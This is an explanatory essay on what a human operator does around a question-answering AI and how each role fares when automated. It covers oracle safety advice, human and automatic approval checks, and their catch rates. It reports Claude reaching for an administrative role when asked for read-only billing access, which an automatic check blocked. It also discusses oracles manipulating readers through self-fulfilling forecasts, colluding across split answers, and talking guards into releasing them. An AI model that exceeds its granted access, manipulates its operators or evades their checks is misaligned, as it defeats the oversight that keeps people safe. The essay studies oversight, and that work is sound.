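# The roles of a human operator around a question-answering AI, and what happens as each is automated

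## A question-answering AI and the person who operates it

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering people's questions. A person reads the answer and decides what to do about it. An agent is an AI system that carries out actions itself and uses their results to choose its next step. Both words describe how an AI is used more than what kind of software it is. A language model is an oracle while someone reads its advice, and it becomes part of an agent once a program passes its output straight to a machine and returns the outcome to the model.

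The operator is the person or group through whom an oracle's answers affect the world. The operator asks a question, vets the oracle's answer, acts on it, observes the result and asks the next question, in a repeated cycle called the loop. Because an oracle has no other way to affect the world, the good or harm it does depends heavily on what the operator does at each step, and on what happens when software takes over a step.

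### Tools, agents and a main loop

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a well-known contrast between an AI that advises (a "tool") and an AI that acts (an "agent"). People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on making superhuman AI safe, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it, partly because its staff seemed to him to neglect this distinction.

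Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well on P. An agent executes A. Karnofsky's usual example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to change the settings or ignore the route. He argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can make the software report the result rather than act on it, and that nearly all existing software has that separation.

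*Tools versus agents*, a short essay on his distinction, describes an AI that someone has asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the first plan scores higher, an agent carries it out, while a tool prints it at the top of a list. The only protection in this example is that a person reads the list and can choose the second plan instead.

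Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either a hostile AI that its makers hoped to keep in a box, or an AI carefully built to want to answer helpfully. His tool had no wishes, and so no reason to mislead anybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute was not persuaded that this made it new, and in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) he renamed it a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to plan what to learn and pick one answer out of all the possible ones. Karnofsky found this argument vague and replied that it did not address the comparison with ordinary software. The LessWrong repost *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his reply in full. The dispute matters for how hard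 an answer is to check, because an AI with a motive to deceive would be much harder to vet, but the operator has to do the same things in both cases. The definition of an oracle given above, by its route into the world, also covers Karnofsky's tool.

A year before the essay, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed this in a phone call and about six weeks of emails, which they then published. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, thought the arrangement was unstable because somebody only had to connect a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal to the oracle. He imagined one that repeatedly queries the oracle for the best packets of data to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. On 25 May he asked whether Karnofsky agreed that it was rather trivial to extend his tool into a "genie" or a "sovereign" by adding a main loop that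 used the tool's predictions to maximise an explicit utility function (a rule that scores every outcome with a number). Tallinn took the two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A genie fulfils wishes and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world, so both count as agents rather than tools.

Karnofsky answered the next day, "Probably though not definitely." His reservation was that a master program that can only send packets of data might not accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. He knew the usual reply, that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to overpower people regardless, and he thought that was also probably, but not definitely, correct.

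On the technical question, then, the two men were close. They differed over whether anyone would build the loop. Karnofsky had called hooking a car up to Google Maps "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", and he expected people to connect software to something that acts only once they were very confident that it was safe. Tallinn pointed to rivalry. Groups with competing systems would be under enormous pressure to cut the time that each system spends waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky granted the pressure and did not think it very relevant. By the end of the exchange he traced most of what still divided him and Tallinn to philosophy and to guesses about how people would use such an AI, with little of it down to computer science. That seems a fair diagnosis, and it means that no fact about the software could have settled the matter in 2011. (Gwern, a writer on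 AI and statistics, expects the pressure to win, as the title of Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests.)

Tallinn's master program does the operator's whole job in a few lines of code. It asks the question in every cycle and sends the packets. It also needs some reading of the oxygen level, or it would have nothing new to put into its next query, which is presumably why Tallinn specified a measurable goal. It accepts every answer, and nothing in his sketch corresponds to a person who reads the recommended packets and refuses to send them. Whoever automates the loop has to replace the asking, acting and reporting back because the loop can't run without them, but it can run without a check on the answers.

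Karnofsky's definition of an agent mentions only execution. A program that carries out each answer but receives no information about the results would satisfy this definition, yet it could not use those results to choose its next step. It falls somewhere between an oracle and an agent as defined above. Karnofsky also suggested that a tool that proposes ways to collect more data could gain autonomy gradually, as its makers let it skip specific steps of human review that had proved to work as intended. Scripting one of the operator's functions means handing it to software in this way, whether to a fixed rule or to another AI.

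An operator can do nothing about harm that an oracle might cause while working out an answer, because reading the answer carefully comes too late. The definition of an oracle assumes that working out the answer has no effects of its own, but Tallinn, in an exchange with Karnofsky, doubted that anyone could easily guarantee this. His extreme example was a system that converts the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. Karnofsky replied that a program can estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do all the time.

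### Four functions and an invented greenhouse

The operator's work falls into four functions: choosing the question, vetting the answer, carrying out the action, and observing the result and feeding it back. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, the manager of a commercial greenhouse asks a question-answering AI about watering every morning. She spends 5 minutes choosing the question, and the AI takes 1 minute to answer it. She then spends 10 minutes vetting the answer, 30 walking the rows and setting valves, and 15 reading meters and entering the readings. The whole process takes 61 minutes, 60 of which are her work.

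*Question choice* is deciding what to ask the AI, in what form and how often. The hypothetical manager might ask how long to run each valve today, which beds can go without water until tomorrow, or how to get the heaviest crop from the least water. The AI would give different advice in each case, even with the same meter readings. The manager also chooses whether to ask every morning or once a week, and what to leave unasked.

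*Vetting* is judging whether an answer is true and safe to act on, before anyone acts on it. In her ten minutes the manager compares the proposed schedule with yesterday's, with the weather forecast, and with what she knows about the bed by the door, which floods. With plan approval, she accepts or refuses the whole day's schedule at once. With step approval, she accepts or refuses one valve setting at a time. The catch rate of either kind of vetting is the share of harmful answers or actions that it stops. If ten schedules in a year would have damaged the crop and she refuses seven of them, her catch rate is 70 per cent. An operator's role is nominal if an automatic "yes" could replace her without changing any outcome, as it could if the manager approved every schedule she was shown.

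*Execution* means carrying out the action an answer recommends. It takes up half of the manager's hour, and it is the function that Karnofsky's tool is designed to leave to the user.

The last function is *observation and feedback*, two steps that can occur separately. Observation is finding out what the action did, including effects that nobody asked about. Feedback is giving those findings to the AI so that they shape its next answer. The invented manager does both within fifteen minutes, reading a moisture meter and typing in the results. But she may also notice yellowing leaves and type in only the moisture readings, in which case she has observed the yellowing without feeding it back. A moisture sensor wired directly to the AI produces the opposite case, in which the AI receives data that no person has seen.

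It is sometimes unclear which of two adjacent roles a piece of work belongs to. Suppose the hypothetical manager gets a schedule that would drown the seedlings, so she rewords her question and tries again. Judging the schedule to be bad is vetting. Rewording the question is question choice, because it changes the AI's input and does not evaluate its output. The distinction matters because someone who rewords a question until they like the answer can seem to be checking the answers when they may not have checked any.

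Vetting and execution are hard to tell apart when the manager changes her mind at a valve. She has approved the schedule, but when she reaches the bed by the door, she sees standing water and leaves that valve shut. Although she is already carrying out the plan, she makes this decision before acting on the valve, so it counts as step-by-step vetting, and turning the next valve is execution again.

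Execution can just as easily include observation. While she opens a valve, she hears a pipe hissing and realises that half the water is going into the floor. Finding out what an action did counts as observation even when it happens by accident, though job descriptions don't mention this kind. An owner who buys motorised valves to automate execution also removes some of this observation, without intending to.

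At the end of the round, the operator may give feedback and ask the next question in the same message. When the manager types that bed four was dry at noon and asks whether it needs more water, the report is feedback and the request is question choice. If she enters the reading for bed four and leaves out the other eleven beds, selecting which results the AI receives is still feedback, though it steers the next answer about as strongly as a change of wording would.

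A comment beneath *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* raises a complication that applies to all of these boundaries. When a tool predicts the outcome of an action, it may predict what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program displays it as advice. In the hypothetical greenhouse, these are the same only if the manager follows the recommendation. If she habitually gives each bed half the suggested water, the soil in bed four gets less water when the program recommends twenty minutes of watering than when the bed is actually watered for twenty minutes. To predict the effect of displaying its advice, the system has to model the manager as well as the tomatoes.

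### Earlier divisions of the operator's work

Engineers were dividing up the work of overseeing a machine long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied what he called supervisory control, in which a human directs a computer that runs a power station, an aircraft or an undersea vehicle. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describe a cycle of five steps. The supervisor plans, which includes setting subgoals; instructs the computer; monitors its work and makes small adjustments; intervenes when something has to stop or goes wrong; and learns from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting alternate at very short intervals, intervening leads back to new instructions at intermediate intervals, and learning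 changes the plans only over long periods.

In the same year, Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) used "teach" for giving instructions and added a sixth item, discovering when the machine has failed or finished. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated piece, also lists six, but its extra item is diagnosing problems, and it has programming in place of teaching. Nothing suggests that he thought only one of these lists was right. How to divide a continuous job into functions, including the four used here, is partly a matter of convenience.

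Sheridan's supervisor only partly matches an oracle's operator, because Sheridan's machines act and an oracle only answers questions. Planning corresponds to question choice, and monitoring to observation. Teaching corresponds to asking a question when the instruction goes to an oracle, and to execution when it goes to a valve. Intervening has no exact counterpart, because Sheridan's supervisor interrupts a process that is already running, while an oracle's operator can refuse beforehand, which is vetting. In Sheridan's cycle, the human learns from experience and plans better next time, whereas feedback passes that experience to the AI.

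A diagram in the 1984 paper comes closer still. Sheridan drew a human operator between a controlled process and a decision aid, which he described as a question-answerer and advice-giver. The operator sends questions (Q) to the aid, and the aid returns answers (A). The aid could be an expert system, the rule-based AI of the time, or a second person, such as a coach who shouts advice to an athlete. It is in effect an oracle, though Sheridan did not call it one. He gave separate symbols to the measurements that reach the operator (Y) and those that reach the aid (Y′), and noted that each set can include things the other lacks. The yellow leaves in the invented greenhouse, for example, are in Y but not in Y′. Builders had so far used such aids for important but unhurried decisions, such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting. By 1984 there were plans to use them in nuclear power plants,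 where an operator would have limited time to weigh the advice.

The other division that later writers often use comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It has four parts: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Designers can automate each part to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may gather all its data by machine and leave every action to a person. This division is more detailed than a single scale of autonomy. The table matches both schemes to the operator's functions. The matching is approximate, and none of these writers proposed it.

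| Operator's function | Supervisor's role in Sheridan | Stage in Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question choice | Plan; teach, where the instruction is a question | No counterpart |
| Vetting | Intervene, but before the action | Decision and action selection |
| Execution | Teach, where the instruction goes to a machine | Action implementation |
| Observation | Monitor | Information acquisition |
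| Feedback | Learn, though in the human | Information acquisition, from the AI's side |

The table omits information analysis because the oracle does it. In the invented greenhouse, that analysis takes one of the sixty-one minutes, and the manager's work takes the other sixty. The oracle and the manager share decision and action selection, with the oracle recommending a schedule and the manager deciding whether to adopt it.

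The empty cell is the most revealing difference. The four stages begin with gathering information and include no step for deciding what the information is for. That omission is probably reasonable when a designer has fixed the task in advance, as with an aircraft on its final approach. But an oracle will take a question about anything, so someone has to choose one. Sheridan's "plan" comes closer to including this choice, although the supervisor sets subgoals under task goals that someone else has supplied. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that supervisory control systems can never be completely closed, because the human must remain able to set subgoals. Tallinn's main loop does close the system, since a person writes the goal once, before the first cycle, and chooses no questions after that.

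## Choosing the questions

Choosing the questions is the only one of the operator's roles that can prevent harm before an answer exists. A question's wording determines what the answer is about, how open-ended it can be, and whether anyone can check it or undo its effects. The manager of the hypothetical greenhouse risks little by asking how long to run valve four today, because the answer is a number of minutes that she can compare with yesterday's, and she can shut the valve if the bed floods. If she asks how to double her profit, the answer might involve staff, pesticides or a bank loan, and she may not know for a year whether the advice was good.

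No wording makes a question safe in all circumstances. When the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, invited suggestions in an online thread, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one commenter objected to the request itself. The objection seems right, because a question that is safe in one setting can be unsafe in another, depending on how the AI works, what it knows, how well its makers have confined it and what people do with the answers. Advice about which questions to ask can still lower the risk.

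### Advice on what to ask

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives operators six pieces of advice. They should ask for predictions before they ask for solutions to problems, keep questions narrow, and avoid long, undirected conversations with the oracle. They should prefer answers that they can check independently and solutions that they can reverse. They should also publish their list of questions in advance and put it to a vote that needs a nine-tenths majority. The paper is about oracles far more intelligent than their users, but most of this advice also helps with an oracle that is simply wrong.

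A prediction leaves the operator to decide what to do, whereas the solution to a problem is already a plan for somebody to carry out. Predictions also build up a track record, because anyone can wait and see whether they come true. But publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrated this with 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers listen to an oracle's profit forecasts. Once a forecast is public, a company earns 70 per cent of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6. A forecast of 10.5 comes out exactly right, since 70 per cent of 6 is 4.2 and 60 per cent of 10.5 is 6.3. An oracle whose training rewards accuracy would learn to forecast 10.5, and its perfect score would conceal that the forecast had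 raised the profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

Their remedy is a "counterfactual oracle". At a few randomly chosen times, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward for it. Its best strategy is then to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on the 26 companies, its error fell to zero on the unread forecasts but not on the public ones. The operator would read a forecast of 6 for a company that goes on to make 7.8. Warnings pose a different problem, because people usually want to prove them false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*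 (2021) points out that a useful answer about future risks should be a self-negating prophecy, and an oracle rewarded for being right has no reason to offer one.

A question can also ask for a prediction but produce a plan. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would get useful information out of an oracle without adding risk. "Superintelligent Agents", an entry beneath his post *Contest*, proposes asking the oracle to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. Each question asks for a prediction, but a program that keeps asking and carries out every answer is an agent, much like Tallinn's master program with an imaginary committee added.

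The case for *narrow questions* is that a short list of possible answers leaves little room for a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" chooses from a list that people have judged safe, which in the extreme case contains only yes and no. But safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, and they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the rest. Unless they can check the first half on its own before asking for the second, the two oracles could collude on a 10-bit message that nobody has judged safe.

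The same thing can happen without any collusion. Suppose the manager asks twelve questions, one for each bed, and each time the oracle recommends 20 minutes of watering. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they come to 240 minutes, and her tank holds enough for 180. The answers add up to a plan for the whole greenhouse that she never asked for, and it leaves the last three beds dry.

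Narrow questions can also combine across time. In another entry in Armstrong's contest, the oracle predicts the message its user will write a week later for their past self. Each prediction covers only a week, but the message might pass on something the oracle said that week about the week after. This could repeat until text from the distant future, possibly written by a hostile AI, reaches the present. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* records a $150 prize for finding this "bucket chain" flaw.

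People don't have to trust the oracle if they can check its answer independently. *The NP genie*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, collects questions with this property. One asks what happened to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, and where to find remains that would confirm the answer. The second part gives people a place to search. Some questions also require a comparison. If a funder asks which research project will succeed and funds only the one the oracle names, there is nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

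Checking whether an answer is true can fail to reveal the harm it would cause. Suppose the hypothetical manager asks which cheap product will clear the whitefly from bed four by Friday. The question is narrow and sounds harmless, and she can check the answer by counting the whitefly on Friday. The product works, but its fumes injure the people who pick the tomatoes. She asked only about clearing the whitefly, so her check didn't test whether the product was safe for people.

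*Reversible solutions* limit the harm from a mistake if somebody notices it in time. If the manager in the example switches to a fertiliser that the oracle recommends, she can switch back whenever she likes. But if salt builds up in the soil for two months before the leaves turn yellow, switching back won't remove it. Some answers, such as a recipe for a poison, do harm as soon as people know them, because an operator who declines to follow the recipe still can't make everyone who has read it forget it.

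The advice against *long, undirected conversations* is mainly a defence against persuasion. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, recounts an informal experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and argued by text with people who would earn $10 for keeping him in. He persuaded three out of five to let him out. Five games with a human playing the AI reveal little about any particular system, but they suggest that guards overestimate their resolve. An open-ended conversation also lets the AI influence the subject, so the operator unintentionally gives up some control over which questions are asked. A drawback of the advice is that people often discover through conversation that their question was ambiguous. It is also hard to say what counts as long, since even the invented manager's one question a day adds up to 365 exchanges in a year.

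*A published list and a nine-tenths vote* let more people examine a question before anyone asks it, and one of them may know about fumes. The vote also stops a single operator from putting a harmful question to the oracle alone. Because the list comes first, the oracle's answers can't influence what is on it. This seems worth the delay for a few momentous questions. A greenhouse can't hold a ballot every morning, so its owners would have to approve a type of question instead, such as "How long should each valve run today?", and trust the manager with the details. Voters can also miss the same danger. If nine-tenths of them had never heard of the product for whitefly, they would probably have approved that question.

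### Top-level questions and sub-questions

All six pieces of advice concern questions that a person writes down. To answer one, an oracle must first settle many others. A top-level question expresses what the operator wants to know or achieve, and its sub-questions are those that somebody or something must answer along the way. The invented manager's top-level question is how to water today. Its sub-questions include how dry bed four is, how much rain to expect, and whether a healthy crop matters more than a low water bill. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes how a language model's single answer hides decisions about how to frame the question, what to assume and what to value.

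Sub-questions are easier to hand to software than top-level questions, because there are many of them and they recur. The operator can also judge a sub-question by whether it helps to answer the question above it, but has no higher question by which to judge a top-level one. The simplest way to script the asking is with a template. The hypothetical manager could save her morning question with blanks for the date and the meter readings, and schedule it to be sent at six o'clock without her. After that, a model could write its own sub-questions each morning, asking for a weather forecast one day and the age of the seedlings the next. At each stage she makes fewer choices, and the earlier ones become harder to revisit. For example, if her template has no space for the colour of the leaves, the morning question will never mention it.

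Programmers who work with AI already divide their decisions in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. *coding agents reward expertise*, a blog post about the study, puts these shares at about 70 and 80 per cent, and cautions that these are a company's data about its own product, sorted partly by AI models. Many decisions about how to write a program answer sub-questions, such as which method to use or what to test. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction, so each of their top-level questions probably left more sub-questions to the AI. The figures describe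 how people use the product, and don't show whether Claude would have planned well on its own.

An experiment with 150 AI agents suggests that the sub-questions an operator hands over can change the main answer. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave each agent the same ten years of trading records for one American investment fund and the same six hypotheses to test, including one about how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had grown by a median of 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that counted shares found that it had fallen by a median of 4.6 per cent a year. Both measures are legitimate, and they can easily move in opposite directions when the share price rises. The choice of measure, a sub-question left to the agents, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their estimates for volume. An operator who had asked a single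 agent would have received a confident figure without learning that this choice had determined whether it was positive or negative.

The choice also varied with the model's supplier. Of the 150 agents, all running on Anthropic's models, only 60 counted shares, while 34 of 35 agents running on OpenAI's models did so in a follow-up test. The larger experiment may exaggerate how much an ordinary question leaves open, since specifying "in shares" would have removed this disagreement. But an operator would have to realise that there was a choice before specifying it.

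Even a very precise question leaves many choices to the AI. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three data sets, and fixed both the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. One task was to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Analyses that an AI auditor had accepted as valid still found effects in opposite directions, because the agents had made different choices about matters such as which other variables to take into account and which years to combine. A public vote on the top-level question would not have settled these choices, and lists prepared in advance miss many of them. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues found that about a third of 1,120 analytic choices fell outside the fixed list they had prepared, and at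 least one unlisted choice changed a conclusion.

Gao and Xiao later built a system that makes the sub-questions explicit. It tests how far a published study's conclusion depends on the way its authors analysed their data. One AI agent lists the decisions they could have made differently, a second grades each option, and others run the remaining combinations and check the code. Across ten studies, the first agent found between 10 and 28 decisions per study, with a total of 138 to 266 options per study. The second agent rejected 281 of the 1,857 options as invalid. Before a run starts, a person reviews one configuration file, drafted by an AI, which names the claim under test. The human still chooses the study and decides what it means if a conclusion turns out to be fragile, but software has taken over nearly every question in between, at a median cost of $56 per study.

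### Can an AI choose good questions?

Scripting the top-level question as well would require an AI that can tell which questions are worth asking. Research on this has looked at scientific questions, with mixed results. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison of 49 research proposals from an AI with 49 from humans, in which 104 researchers took part. Reviewers who did not know where the proposals came from rated the AI's as more novel and found no significant difference in feasibility. The comparison was uneven because the AI generated many ideas and selected from them, while each human contributed one. The organisers had also chosen the seven topics beforehand, so the AI only proposed ideas within them.

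Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied an earlier step, coming up with research questions. They used AI models to reconstruct 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers, then gave other models the background literature and asked for five new questions each time. Judges scored the questions on originality, how well they addressed a gap in earlier work, and how far they went beyond the obvious. AI judges tended to prefer the AI's questions to those from the papers, and more strongly when they saw the two side by side. Human experts preferred the questions from the papers and found many of the AI's questions narrow or too dependent on a single source.

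The comparison was hard on the AI because the human questions came from frequently cited papers, so they were much better than a typical researcher's first thought. But the scoring favoured the AI by setting the best of its five attempts against a single human question. The disagreement between the two kinds of judge matters more for anyone who wants to automate the choice of questions, because if one AI proposes questions and another selects among them, the selection may favour questions that experts would have rejected.

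The 2012 advice recommends the narrowness that the experts criticized. A question that stays close to one source is scientifically dull but fairly safe to put to an oracle. An AI might therefore write acceptable sub-questions long before it can be trusted to choose what to investigate.

In a third test, reported in *IntelliAsk* (2026), four experts rated review questions about more than 100 papers without knowing who had written each question. Human reviewers scored 1.57 out of 3, which shows that even reviewers ask mediocre questions. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with no special training for the task, scored 0.05, but it is old by 2026 standards, so its score is weak evidence about newer systems.

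### When the asker is the problem

Careful question choice protects against a bad oracle only if the operator has good intentions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe agent because groups with opposed values can agree that it should stay confined and answer accurately. In the paper's words, "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant" to a safe oracle. This helps the builders but endangers everyone else, because an accurate oracle is equally useful to both men. A malicious operator can follow most of the 2012 advice and be more dangerous for it, since narrow questions with checkable answers are also useful for planning a crime. Only the published list and the vote can stop such an operator, and they work only if the operator can't reach the oracle without them.

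Milder influence than that from the asker can still do damage. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents five different framings of the same task. One described the hypothesis as implausible, and the most extreme openly encouraged the agent to search for results that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the latter, depending on the data set. The auditor rejected 57 per cent of the runs with the most extreme framing, against 23 per cent with neutral wording, but the framing also shifted the results among the runs it accepted. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. An operator who wants a particular answer can therefore ask for it, discard the runs that fail the audit, and present one of the others as a sound analysis.

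Even a well-meaning operator chooses each question after reading the last answer, so the oracle has some influence over what it is asked. Commenters on Armstrong's contest worried that an oracle trying to score well on later questions might answer the first in a way that leads to an easier second one. Resetting the AI between questions helps, but the operator still remembers the answers. An oracle can also influence the questions without trying to. If the oracle in the invented greenhouse attributes every poor harvest to dry soil, the manager will go on asking about water and may never ask about light.

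Gao and Xiao saw something similar in their agents. After the first round, they showed each agent the five highest-rated reports and let it revise its own. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87 per cent switched to counting shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao could find no analytical reason for this near-random switching and attributed it to imitation. Human operators may be less impressionable than these AI agents. But once a model writes the sub-questions, the earlier answers influence a model, and the operator may never see that the question has changed.

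## Vetting the answers

The operator has to vet an answer before anyone acts on it, because afterwards the operator can only limit or repair the damage. A well-chosen question makes a bad answer less likely, but the oracle can still be mistaken, and the question may have left out something important. People who talk about keeping a human "in the loop" usually seem to mean that someone vets the AI's output, and they tend to assume that this person will notice when something is wrong.

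### Truth, plans and steps

Judging whether an answer is true means comparing it with something else, such as a meter reading, a textbook or a separate calculation. In the greenhouse example, if the AI's answer is that bed four is dry, the manager can check by feeling the soil. A true answer can still be unsafe to act on, as with the product that cleared the whitefly but injured the pickers.

With plan approval, the manager makes one decision a day and sees all twelve waterings together, so she has a chance to notice that they need more water than the tank holds. Step approval requires 4,380 decisions a year instead of 365, and each time she sees only one valve's 20-minute setting, which has nothing obviously wrong with it.

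But the steps may not match the plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an example from inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role that would have granted full administrative control of the account. Most people would have approved the plan. The problem appeared only when Claude tried to use that role, and an automatic check blocked it.

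Much of the evidence on vetting comes from programming agents. When an agent asks permission before each command, the person who answers has nearly the same role as an oracle's operator who approves steps, except that software then executes the command.

### What an approval rate leaves out

A check's catch rate is the share of harmful answers or actions that it stops, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it stops. It is easy to perfect either rate by making the other worse. For example, a manager who refuses every watering schedule has a catch rate of 100 per cent, but her tomatoes die from lack of water.

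How often a reviewer approves requests reveals neither rate. Suppose three invented reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| Invented reviewer | Requests approved | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops exactly the harmful ones | 990 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses ten harmless ones on a whim | 990 | 0% | 1% |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

A perfect reviewer and a useless one can both approve 99 per cent of requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. Nobody has a complete list of those in ordinary work, so researchers usually plant harmful requests themselves and count how many the reviewer stops.

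When harm is rare, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a check stops 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would stop 9 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six refusals would be mistakes. A person who sees this day after day may reasonably start to ignore the alarms.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

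Anthropic tested how well people vet steps before approving them. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the automatic check that it was about to make the default in place of users' approval.

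The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the automatic check stopped 937 (89.0 per cent). Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed. The testers and the check must therefore have stopped 137 of the same commands (143 minus 6), which leaves 110 that neither stopped.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
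|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both the person and the check, and let either one veto a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is 76 percentage points more than the person alone and about half a point more than the check alone, which stopped 89.0 per cent.

The low human catch rate explains most of this, but the testers and the check also tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the check caught, but only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, and the combined catch rate would have reached 90.5 per cent. Six is a small number, but the pattern suggests that a second reviewer may be weakest on the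 cases where the first one fails.

Results in medicine have been similarly disappointing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors worked with a language model on diagnosis or treatment. The doctors did better with the model than with conventional resources in two of the trials, but doctor and model together did not clearly beat the model alone in any of them. The trials scored the quality of answers, which is broader than whether harmful ones were stopped. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a competent person and a competent AI will do better together than either would alone.

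Testers also stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Boredom is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study calls for caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product and wanted to show that the automatic check was safe. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, so none of their own files were at risk and they had little sense of which folders mattered. A programmer who has spent a year on a database would probably be quicker to notice a command that deletes it. However, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

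The missing false-alarm rate is a more serious gap. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent figure alone can't show that the check is good. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses the check, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. That makes constant blocking unlikely, but nobody has published how many of those refusals were right. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and both reviewers might have missed a subtler one.

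None of this seems likely to reverse the result for routine prompts. To match the check, programmers on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. For changes to important live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

### Rejected plans and harmful sessions

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic suspects that many of them click through by reflex, but the approval rate can't prove it. If 1 per cent of the prompts were harmful, a rejection rate of 3 per cent would fit either a reviewer who stopped every harmful command and about 2 per cent of the harmless ones, or a reviewer who stopped nothing harmful at all. The experiment with planted commands makes Anthropic's suspicion more believable, as does the fact that many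 users write rules to approve whole classes of command in advance.

The same users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, 13 times the rate for single steps, so they evidently read the plans. But many of these rejections may reflect preferences and prevent no harm. For example, a programmer might prefer a different library, or realise while reading the plan that she wanted something else. No one tested users with deliberately dangerous plans, so it is unknown what share of them Claude Code users would catch.

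Plan approval isn't a nominal role, since an automatic "yes" would have changed the outcome in 39 per cent of cases. However, a person can influence the work heavily without making it any safer.

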